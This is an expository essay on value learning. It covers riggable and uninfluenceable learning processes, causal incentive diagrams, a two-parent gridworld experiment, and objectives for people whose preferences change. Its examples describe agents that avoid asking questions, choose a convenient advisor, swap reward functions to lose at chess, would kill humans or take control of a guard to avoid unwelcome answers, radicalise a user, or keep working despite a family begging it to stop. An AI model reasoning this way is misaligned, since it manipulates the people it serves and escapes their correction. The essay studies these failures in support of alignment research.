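When the family was certain to say "keep" on Friday, the indifferent assistant's choice depended on the price of a van. A Bayesian learner that can predict this answer already has p = 1, so it keeps the papers whatever the van costs. Suppose instead that it can't predict the answer, so p is still 0.5, and that a van costs s more next week than today. The assistant pays this extra only if the family says "clear", so waiting is worth 2 − 0.5s, while clearing the attic now is worth 0.5. It waits unless s is more than 3, the full benefit of clearing out unwanted papers.

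The assistant need not ask at once, though. Suppose that phoning the family on holiday reduces the value of the outcome by 0.3, asking on Friday reduces it by 0.05, and going without the space until Friday reduces it by 0.1 if the papers are clutter. Asking today is worth 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Waiting loses 0.05 on average for the space and 0.05 for the question, so it is worth 1.9. The assistant therefore leaves the papers where they are and asks on Friday. Delay does little harm here because keeping the papers leaves both options open.

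Economists call this kind of caution the precautionary effect. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) compares people who expect to learn more before a second decision with people who don't. Those who expect to learn maximise the same objective plus the value of the new information, a value that depends on their first decision. If this value shrinks as the first decision gets larger, they choose a smaller one.

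The assistant first decides how much of the attic to clear today. If it clears a fraction x, and the scores are proportional to the amount cleared, the family's answer will later be worth 1.5(1 − x). An assistant that expects no answer has nothing to wait for, so it clears the whole attic today if delay lowers the score at all. An assistant that expects an answer clears nothing today if delay lowers the score only slightly.

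The learner can also go wrong by never asking. At p = 0.9 the answer is worth 0.35. If the penalty for asking is higher than that, the assistant keeps the papers indefinitely, and a family that regards them as clutter goes without the space. The family can still correct this mistake by raising the subject itself, unlike throwing the papers away, which is irreversible.

### Separate conditions for information and control

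*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check for the two incentives without numbers, using a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes represent the agent's decision and its utility.

Everitt and colleagues test whether a variable could be worth knowing by adding an arrow from it to the decision, as if the agent could observe it. The variable passes if it then provides information about the utility beyond what the agent's decision and other observations already provide. A variable passes the test for control if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. They prove for both tests that the incentive cannot arise if the variable fails, and that it does arise for some choice of the numbers if the variable passes.

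Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses posts to show a user and gets its utility from clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so they are worth knowing, but the posts cannot change them. The posts can change the opinions the user holds after reading, which also affect the clicks. The system may therefore gain by changing those later opinions, for example with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changes to the user's opinions no longer affect its utility.

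The family's wishes before anyone asks are like the user's original opinions. They affect the Bayesian assistant's score, but its decision cannot affect them, so it can gain by learning them but not by controlling them. If the score depends instead on what the family ends up saying, the assistant's conduct can affect the score through the answer, so it may gain by manipulating the family. If the assistant's values are frozen, neither the wishes nor the answer affects its score, so it has no incentive to learn the wishes or control the answer. An assistant cannot have both incentives for the same variable, because Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect.

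They also distinguish an incentive to control a variable from value of control, which a variable has if the agent would do better by being able to set it. The family's original wishes have value of control, since an assistant that could choose them would choose w and score 3 instead of 2. The assistant has no incentive to control them because it cannot change them. This is why the diagram must refer to the wishes the family had before the assistant arrived, not to what the family wants now.

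Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover a single decision, do not measure how strong an incentive is, and require the designers to know what causes what. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for a value learner, because someone has to make the agent treat an answer as an effect of people's wishes and not as what makes a value correct.

### Christiano's case for the plain Bayesian approach

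*Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, a 2014 post, states that conservation would hold automatically if morality were "something real and objective", and that otherwise it is something to aim for in a design. In the discussion under *Proper value learning through indifference*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that designers could already get conservation automatically. They could give the agent beliefs about what is really valuable, spread over utility functions on a common scale, and have it maximise expected utility given its uncertainty about facts and values. The agent could not change its values by controlling what it hears, just as it could not change physical facts by controlling the news, and it would value information correctly. Christiano saw no reason to replace a well-understood approach to learning with something ad hoc.

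Armstrong replied that this could go disastrously wrong, because nobody has a good rule for updating beliefs about values. Suppose the rule is that something is bad if and only if a human says so. An AI that would prefer not to learn that its plan is bad can make sure it never does by killing all the humans. A better rule would refer to what people would have said freely, without pressure or manipulation, but somebody would have to define "freely", "pressure" and "manipulation".

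Christiano answered that a Bayesian can't distort facts by controlling the evidence it receives unless the facts really depend on that evidence, as they do under Armstrong's rule. In the natural model, people say that something is bad because they don't want it. If the agent has pressured them, it knows that the pressure explains what they say, so it can't conclude much about what they want. An agent that expects people to call its plan bad should conclude, before it asks, that the plan is probably bad. He thought that almost any practical system would make this inference.

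Armstrong's example in the same thread, of a child who hasn't asked whether it may eat the cookies, shows where the two disagree. The child is better off not asking if eating them becomes wrong only when a parent says so, but gains nothing by keeping quiet if it is wrong whenever the parent doesn't want it. Another commenter proposed building an agent for which an action is wrong whenever its creator doesn't want it, while "glossing over" how to define what the creator wants.

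Another participant doubted that Christiano's model was as rudimentary as he had called it. A system has to recognise that it is interfering with what people say and not with what they want, which may be difficult when it is modelling a person's mind. Christiano agreed that nobody could yet build a model that did this reliably, but he expected better versions of the same kind of model to manage it. He thought the hard part was pointing to the right piece of the model, and that designers could do this by describing any one situation free of pressure, without defining pressure precisely.

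Christiano makes the stronger argument about incentives. If the agent's values depend on a fact it can't change, and it treats people's answers as evidence of that fact, it has the usual reasons to ask and no reason to manipulate the answers. But Armstrong's example shows that this depends on how the designer defines those values. If the designer defines them by what people say instead of what people want, the agent again has a reason to manipulate the answers, even if the rest of its Bayesian design is correct.

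Armstrong admits in the 2015 paper that "it isn't clear how to design such an agent". One idea he mentions is to start with rough probabilities for values and facts and adjust them until the required equalities hold. He doesn't know whether this can work in general, or whether a few extreme values would disrupt it.

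## An experiment with two parents and a choice of career

An agent whose values depend on what people say, instead of what they want, has a reason to care whom it asks. Armstrong and colleagues built a small simulation of such an agent for *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. The simulation is based on a story about a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask either parent. The child takes the first answer as final, and banking is the easier career to succeed in.

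The simulation is a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. This one is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is one square north of the start, and a stethoscope is one square south. The agent asks a parent by stepping onto that parent's square. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

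The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope. Both deduct 0.1 for every step. Until the agent asks someone, it gives each function half the weight, so the money is worth 5 to it and the stethoscope 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues trained the agent by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each move leads to in each situation. They trained it 1,000 times for each version of the experiment and averaged the results. A situation is one of the twelve squares combined with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). Because the belief is part of the situation, Q-learning takes into account future changes to the agent's reward function, which it may otherwise ignore. The estimated value of stepping onto a parent's square therefore includes the value of what the agent will believe afterwards.

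The comparison agent is a counterfactual learner, whose correct values are what people would have said if it had followed a fixed default policy. Here the default policy is to walk east to the mother, so her answer is correct by definition, whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues also score the ordinary agent against the mother's answer. The four versions of the experiment differ only in what the parents will say.

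| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | True score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
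| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

### A needless question and a refusal to ask

In the first version, the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The ordinary agent walks to the mother, hears "banker" and walks back, which takes five steps instead of one. It asks her even though it knows what she would say, because its weights change only when somebody answers. It avoids the father, although he is nearer, because he would say "doctor" and leave it with 0.7 at most. Its good true score is partly luck, because it would still have gone to the mother if the father had been the right parent to ask, and its true score would then have been −0.5.

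The detour loses 0.4 under either reward function, much like the cooking robot's trip to the lever. In the paper's terms, the agent sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that some other plan is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it follows its best plan. They also prove that, for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions that the answers lead to with others so that the agent's best plan sacrifices reward with certainty.

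An agent can also make this sacrifice by not asking. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* imagines an agent that can either give someone heroin or ask them first. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving the drug and 7 to asking. If it asks, they say no, and it learns a function that assigns −1 to giving the drug and 1 to asking. Asking is 2 points better under both functions. But the agent expects 5 from giving the drug and 1 from asking, so it gives the drug without asking.

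The ordinary agent also refuses to ask in the second version of the experiment. Both parents would say "doctor", and asking the father would leave the agent with 0.7. It takes the money instead, which is worth 4.9 on its half-and-half weights but −0.1 by the mother's answer. Armstrong's Cake or Death agent stayed ignorant for the same reason. The refusal depends on how much easier banking is. If the money were worth less than 1.6 instead of 10, the agent would ask.

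The refusal also weakens the earlier objection that an agent needs a model of people's feedback to manipulate it. The agent on the grid has no explicit model of its parents, only a table of estimates. After enough episodes, the table gives a lower value to stepping onto a parent's square than to taking the money. An agent can therefore learn to avoid a question without understanding why the answer would be unwelcome, if it can repeat the experience many times.

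More careful rules can lead to the same refusal. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes an AI that wants to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. Suppose its rule is to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is honest, then ask that guard and take the answer as the truth. It is now 98% sure that the red guard is honest. If it expects the red guard to say "cake" but would find death easier to provide, it does best to stop investigating. A powerful enough AI could use the delay to take control of the guard.

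### An answer from the wrong parent

In the third version, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and their answers are independent. The agent can't change these odds, so the learning process is unriggable, and the agent does ask. It asks the father because he is nearer, and scores 9.7 or 0.7 depending on his answer, an average of 5.2. But the mother disagrees with him half the time, and the agent then scores −0.3 when judged by her answer, so its true average is 2.45. The comparison agent walks farther to ask the mother and averages 5.0.

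An agent that took the money without asking anyone would have a true average of 4.9, twice that of the ordinary agent, which asks the father. The father's answer contains no information about the mother's, so the ordinary agent takes two extra steps to get advice that is no better than a coin toss, and then follows it. If the parents swapped places, it would ask the mother, again only because she was nearer, and have a true average of 5.2.

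In the fourth version, the parents always agree, so the father is as good a source as the mother, and both agents ask him. The ordinary agent behaves as it did in the third version and expects the same score. An observer who saw it ask a parent and follow the advice could not tell whether the advice was any good.

I. J. Good's argument for free information helps explain this. The agent gains when its probabilities spread out around an unchanged average, whether the cause is evidence about what people want or something irrelevant that the agent has to treat as settling the matter. Unriggability fixes only the average. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example in which a coin toss determines the reward function. The AI's expected reward function is the same whether or not it looks at the coin, but looking reduces the remaining variance in its belief from 1/4 to 0. An unriggable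 process can therefore leave the agent still wanting an answer without making it care whether the answer is right.

The same post accepts an odd-sounding consequence of this. If the AI asks one of the two guards at random and takes the reply as the truth, this counts as proper learning, because the reply rules out half of the possible combinations of guard and preference and the AI cannot push the reply towards "cake" or "death". But if the guard is the liar, the AI learns the opposite of what people want.

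In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot doesn't yet know whether its job is tidying or cooking, and a human will later choose between them with equal probability. The robot could instead pick its own reward function at random straight away, with the same odds and without asking anyone. This is unriggable, and the robot may prefer it because it then knows its job immediately.

The assistant in the attic could do the same if it treated a coin toss as a valid answer. Suppose the family will decide on Friday and is equally likely to say "keep" or "clear". If the assistant tosses a coin today, it becomes certain of v or w and expects a score of 2, the same as if it waited for an honest answer. But by the probabilities it started with, tossing the coin is worse than clearing the attic without asking anyone.

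Armstrong and colleagues also give an example from chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function gives it 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing, the opposite of what was intended. Each function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

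Ryan Carey, in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), compares unriggability and uninfluenceability to treatment effects in statistics. A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, though it matters a great deal to each patient. Carey suggests that unriggability means roughly that the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function on average, while uninfluenceability means it has no effect in any individual case. The chess agent's swap has no average effect on the reward function but reverses the goal in every case.

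### The two definitions

Armstrong and colleagues define both properties for an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. A complete history h is the full list of these actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that gives each reward function r a probability P(r | h) for every complete history. (The letters here are slightly different from the paper's.) The weighted average of the reward functions is itself a reward function:

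e(h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) × r

A policy π is a complete plan for how to act in any situation. The learning process is unriggable if, for every partial history g,

Σₕ P(h | g, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. In words, whatever the agent has seen so far, no plan can change the reward function it will have on average at the end.

The definition of uninfluenceable refers to environments. An environment m determines how likely each observation is after any series of actions, and the agent starts with a probability for each environment it thinks possible. The learning process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule P(r | m), which links reward functions directly to environments, such that for every r and h

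P(r | h) = Σₘ P(r | m) × P(m | h)

The history now matters only as evidence about the environment. The agent can affect how much evidence it gathers, but it can't change which environment it is in. Its average belief about a fixed fact does not depend on its plans, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

When the parents always agree, the required rule is easy to find. The banker function is correct in the environment where both say "banker", and the doctor function is correct in the one where both say "doctor". The agent can learn which environment it is in by asking either parent.

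No such rule exists when all four pairs of answers are equally likely. If the agent asks the mother and hears "banker", it is certain of the banker function, even though the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The banker function must then be correct in the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". But if the agent asks the father and hears "doctor", the doctor function must be correct in that same environment, by the same reasoning. The two functions cannot both be certain in one environment, so the process is influenceable.

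In all four versions of the experiment, the agent follows the rule of believing the first parent it asks. Only the probabilities of the parents' answers change, yet the learning process is riggable in the first two versions, unriggable in the third and uninfluenceable in the fourth. A designer who wants an unriggable or uninfluenceable process therefore has to check the agent's beliefs about people as well as its rule for learning from them.

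The chess example shows why the weaker definition is not enough. Before the toss, each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap. Given that the coin will land heads, the swap changes the probability of the reward function that favours white from 1 to 0. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, suggests that an uninfluenceable process is one that remains unriggable given all background information. This is close to the stronger form of conservation of expected ethics.

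### Why an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable twin

Unriggability and uninfluenceability are closer than these examples suggest. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. Constructing the counterpart may require a larger set of environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Because the expected reward functions match, every plan has the same expected score under both processes, so the agent's best plan is also the same.

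With two independent parents, the construction starts with the agent's average before it asks anyone, which is half banker and half doctor. For each environment, it then adds the change that every possible question would cause there. If a parent says "banker", the average moves to pure banker, a change of +1/2 banker and −1/2 doctor. Hearing "doctor" causes the opposite change.

If the parents disagree, the two changes cancel out, and the correct reward function in that environment is 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor. If both say "banker", the changes add up to 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor. On the grid, this function would give 15 points for the money and deduct half a point for picking up the stethoscope. If both say "doctor", the correct function is 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker.

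These functions look strange, but they produce the right averages. When the mother says "banker", the agent thinks it equally likely that the father agrees or disagrees. The average of 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor and 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor is the banker function. When the parents disagree, the function can only be an even mixture, so when they agree, it must give their choice a weight above 1 to keep the average right. That weight grows with the number of people asked. If ten relatives gave independent answers and all said "banker", the same construction would give 5.5 banker − 4.5 doctor.

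The theorem does not stop the agent from asking the wrong parent, because the agent with the uninfluenceable twin also asks the father. That agent is learning about a real feature of its environment, but the feature is an artificial combination of what both parents would say, such as 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor. No parent has ever recommended such a combination, and nobody chose it to reflect what the parents or the child wanted.

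*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a less algebraic version. A ghost has an opinion on the robot's career, waits until the robot has chosen a parent, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The robot hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but now it is learning the ghost's opinion, a fact that its choice of parent cannot affect. The arrangement is also stable, because reading the ghost's diary would change the robot's expectations about both parents equally, unlike reading the diary of one of the two sisters.

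The ghost shows why the introductory post warns that the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments. Koen Holtman, who has written on related safety designs, raises a similar concern in a comment on that post. If people's answers really can be influenced, an agent whose beliefs rule this out may make strange assumptions about the world, which could make it unsafe or very inefficient. He adds that he looked for a simple example to illustrate this but did not find one.

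Holtman's main criticism is that unriggability, as defined mathematically, doesn't prevent the manipulation its name suggests it would. Suppose an agent's reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles, and nothing the agent does can change this function. The learning process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. Holtman considers the paper's approach "most likely a dead end" unless it adds further constraints, such as a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

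His example shows a real gap, but the gap comes from the choice of reward function. The smile agent gains nothing by changing its values, so it has no incentive to manipulate in the sense that matters for value learning. It manipulates a person because it values the person's smile. An uninfluenceable learning process could not have prevented this, just as it could not help an agent that correctly learned the ghost's opinion when it should have learned the mother's. "Dead end" seems too strong for a condition that rules out the chess agent's swap and the robot's coin toss, but designers would also need to choose the right facts.

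### How far a gridworld can settle the matter

Someone could work out the best plans on this grid by hand, but the training shows that a standard algorithm can also learn them from experience. That is enough to refute the general claims that an agent which learns its values by asking will want to ask, and that an agent which can't push its learning in one direction will look for the right answer. The experiment doesn't show how often either failure would occur in a larger system.

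The first two results depend on an unusual restriction: the agent can predict the parents' answers but may not use the prediction until it has asked. Paul Christiano had argued that almost any practical system would draw the obvious conclusion from an expected answer before asking. Such a system would neither visit the mother needlessly nor avoid both parents. His argument applies less to the third result, because the agent there can't predict what either parent will say. It goes wrong because its designers told it to believe whoever answers first, which real designers could easily do by accident.

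The comparison agent's success is also fragile. In the third version, it expects 5.0 if it asks the mother and 4.9 if it takes the money without asking. If she stood one square further away, asking would be worth only 4.8, and the comparison agent wouldn't ask either. It has the right target and no incentive to manipulate, but whether the information is valuable enough for it to ask depends on the layout.

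The parents on the grid are much simpler than real people. They always have a definite answer and give it honestly. The agent can choose only whether to ask and whom, so it can't word its question in a leading way, threaten them or offer them money. Other researchers have used richer settings to study feedback that an agent can influence. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) report that their method, which combines people's approval with a decoupled way of collecting it, scales to complex 3D environments.

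Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, a practical difficulty that a bigger simulation would not remove. Designers who want an unriggable or uninfluenceable process therefore have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The experimenters could do this on the grid by marking two squares. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change later.

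## Learning what people would have said without the agent

On the grid with two parents, the comparison agent gained nothing by choosing whom to ask, because the mother's answer was correct by definition. Armstrong and colleagues built this agent with a general method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain the method with three instructions someone might give a new agent about an envelope.

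Suppose the agent must maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago. It can't change that function, so it can only learn what it is. If it must maximise the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the learning process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the function itself. Its designers could instead tell it to maximise whatever function people would have written in the coming hour if the agent had not been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it can't learn from that message what people would have written without it.

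An agent that follows the last instruction is a counterfactual learner, with staying switched off as its default policy. For any default policy π, and with the same letters as before, the rule for the correct reward function is

P(r | m) = Σₕ P(h | π, m) × P(r | h)

where P(r | h) is the original learning process. In words: take an environment, imagine the agent following the default policy in it, and see which reward functions the original process would have arrived at.

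What the new process learns depends only on the environment, so the process is uninfluenceable by definition. It also removes the contradiction that arose when the mother said "banker" and the father said "doctor". If the default policy is to ask the mother, only the banker function is correct in that environment. A robot whose default policy is to wait to hear what its job is also gains nothing by tossing a coin instead, because the toss has no bearing on what the human would have chosen.

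### What today's answers are worth

A counterfactual learner still has a reason to ask questions, because what people say now is evidence about what they would have said under the default policy. The evidence is better the more closely people now resemble the people they would have been under that policy.

In the attic example, let v be correct if the imagined family would have said "keep" and w if it would have said "clear". The assistant starts at p = 0.5 and can ask the real family. The real family's answer has the same probability of matching the imagined one whether the imagined answer is "keep" or "clear".

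| How often the answers match | Expected score after "keep" | Expected score after "clear" | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 2.5 | 1.175 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Asking becomes useless slightly before the answers become random. Once they match less than about 54% of the time, the assistant would clear the attic whichever answer it heard. A leading question that always gets the answer "clear" is also useless, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to manipulate.

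The two families' answers may well match less often over time, mainly because the real family has the assistant's help and the imagined one never did. Suppose that each year there is a one in ten chance that something the assistant does permanently separates the two families' opinions, after which their answers agree only by luck. After ten years the answers match 67% of the time and a question is worth 0.44. After twenty-five years it is worth nothing. A more useful assistant would change the family's life faster, so asking would stop being worthwhile sooner.

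The assistant therefore does best to ask early, before it has had much effect on anyone. Later it may learn more from neighbours who never had an assistant than from the family it works for. If the family comes home and begs it to stop carrying boxes downstairs, it can carry on even though it understands the request and believes the family means it, because it has good evidence that the family would have said "clear" if they had never had an assistant.

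Sometimes people would want this. If the assistant had talked the family into caring about the papers, the family's earlier wishes might be the better guide. But the definition treats a family the assistant has deceived the same as one that has read the letters in the attic and found out what they are. In both cases the real family's new opinion differs from the imagined family's, so it doesn't count.

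### Choosing the default policy

Doing nothing is the obvious default policy. It works for the envelope, because people would have written in it anyway, but it works badly for the grid. If the default policy never asks a parent, the formula gives the same even mixture of banker and doctor in every environment. The agent's values are then fixed, and it would take the money without asking anyone.

Designers can instead choose a default policy that asks. The agent never has to carry it out, so the policy can be more thorough than a real family would tolerate, such as a week of interviews with every member. But the interviews still affect the imagined people, who may eventually say anything to end them. Any slant in the imagined questions also becomes part of the definition. If half the families who want their papers would answer "clear" when asked in a certain tone, and the default policy uses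 that tone, then "clear" counts as the correct answer for those families, and the agent has no reason to look for a fairer wording.

Armstrong and colleagues note that defining terms such as "asking" and "parent" may require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of connecting a program's symbols to the things they stand for. The counterfactual adds more terms to define, such as "switched on". Ordinary meanings are probably enough when the counterfactual involves only an hour and an envelope. Over twenty years, even who belongs to the family becomes unclear, because a child in the real family may not exist in the imagined one.

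### Correcting the agent while it runs

Armstrong and colleagues remark that a process people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable, and the definition shows why. Whether people modify the process depends on what they see the agent do, and the agent can choose what they see. Its plans therefore affect which reward function it will have, on average, at the end.

The counterfactual method could also deal with this by giving authority only to modifications that people would have made under the default policy. But people discover most faults in a system by watching it work. Suppose the designers name the wrong sister as the person whose wishes count, and notice only when the assistant starts to throw out the other sister's letters. In the imagined world they leave the assistant switched off, so they never notice the mistake or correct it. The correction they type in the real world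 therefore has no authority, even though everyone involved agrees that it is right.

This is a serious weakness, because designers are unlikely to get the default policy and all the definitions right on the first attempt. They could allow corrections for a trial period and then freeze the process, but the agent would again have a reason to steer what people type during the trial, and any mistake that remained afterwards would be permanent. A compensation term would remove that incentive, but it would also remove any reason for the agent to help people find the mistakes.

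### When the question changes the answer

The imagined family has so far had a definite answer to give, but real people often don't. Armstrong's 2017 post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives an example from 1950, when Americans' answers to two survey questions depended on which came first. When first asked whether "communist" journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, only 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. When the questions came in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones.

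A counterfactual learner would find most people against communist journalists if its default policy asked about them first, and most people in favour if it asked about them second. Neither order is dishonest, and there is no neutral order. Armstrong thinks the first question made most respondents think of either national security or press freedom, and that it is a mistake to ask for their "real" view.

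*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of similar findings. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are identical. Their preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

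A designer also cannot count on predicting how a question's wording will affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's comparisons. In one experiment, people compared paths through a small artificial world, and the experimenters reworded the question to make the answers fit a particular mathematical model of preference. The new wording shifted the answers significantly, but towards a different model.

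Similarly, the family has not thought about its attic in twenty years. They may say to clear it if the assistant first asks whether anybody needs a spare room, but to keep what is there if it first asks about the grandparents. A rule against influencing what the family wants would forbid both conversations, even if they were honest.

### A model of people who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, to people whose preferences can change and be influenced. A Markov decision process has states of the world, actions that lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and gives each cognitive state its own reward function. The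 system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

Any of these reward functions can score any step, even one taken while the person is in a different state of mind. Designers therefore have to choose which function to use at each step. In the main example, Bob gives 10 points to each step in which an AI system leaves him alone and −100 to each in which it exposes him to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to more theories. If the system stops exposing him, he returns to his natural state.

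Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at that moment. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, less than the 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it earns 100, against 30 for leaving him alone. The best plan for any period longer than two steps is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he did not want at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind.

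| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Ignores his earlier judgement |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Can lock in his first preferences |
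| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Ignores improvements the system could bring about, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Can favour clickbait |
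| Privileged reward | The one the designers select | Depends on their selection | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | All of Bob's possible judgements | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

They find that every objective either leads to undesirable influence in some example or makes the system so cautious that it can do very little. Asking again later doesn't solve this either. If designers periodically relearn Bob's reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he may repeat that he wants more theories.

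The natural shifts objective is the closest of the eight to a counterfactual learner, and it fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he pursues it only if his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates the life. Without the assistant, he would never have become one and would still have the ambition, so the Derek imagined by the objective always favours poetry. The assistant therefore motivates him to become a poet and to remain one, although the real Derek rates each further step at −10. It has no incentive to change Derek's values, and it may have an exact estimate of how he feels.

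Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would if the system did nothing. Any question that leads a family to form a view about its attic is influence under this definition, so the constrained objective rules the question out, however it is worded.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to allow influence that is clearly good. It accepts a plan only if the plan scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it picks one where any other plan that scores higher under one reward function scores lower under another. In the attic, doing nothing keeps the papers, which is worth 1 under v. Suppose the family has no view until the assistant asks, and is then equally likely to settle on "keep" or "clear". A plan to ask and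 follow the answer is worth 1.25 under w but only −0.5 under v, so it fails the test, and the assistant leaves the attic alone without asking.

Even the starting point for these comparisons can be hard to define. A recommender system has to show people something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

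Their most general argument compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired but is glad of once she has energy. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. No formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two differently, so somebody has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable. The learned numbers may leave out important information, such as whether the person would approve of how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept that this information would help, but doubt that designers could collect all of it.

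These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. But they also assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change. This makes the problem more worrying, because even a system with perfect answers to every question about what people want would still have to decide which answers to follow.

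### Limits on influence instead of a ban

Later work has mostly accepted this diagnosis and looked for other remedies. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the ParetoUD test, so a system with this objective would often do nothing in real situations. They regard influence as normal and expected, and propose that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person.

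The first limit is on how much conflict the system may cause between a person's short-term wants, goals, sense of identity and values. The second is on how much the person, given their final preferences, would regret what happened. An honest question about the attic could satisfy both. Kanwal and Tran also separate the system's actions from the way it frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control the framing and the asking, so they are responsible for the order of the questions.

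The limit on regret shares a weakness with the final reward objective, because both judge the system by preferences it has helped to form. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran intend other limits, including one on manipulation, to catch such cases, but these require telling good influence from bad, which is hard. Somebody also has to set the level of each limit. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a starting point, and it is not yet clear whether a system could measure any of this.

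*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern from one user to a whole population, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with changing circumstances, how people are connected, and differences between them. An assistant that adapts to a user's present preferences can fall behind when the user or the society changes. A counterfactual learner could also fall behind, because it follows changes in an imagined society where nobody has such an assistant.

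### Whether there is a fact to learn

How much of this matters depends partly on whether people have values before anyone asks about them. Armstrong's post *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two uncertain questions. The first is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched well enough to rule it out, but the question has a definite answer. The second is whether Argentina's win over England in the 1986 World Cup was a proper victory, given that Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand. That depends on what one means by victory, and no further evidence would settle it.

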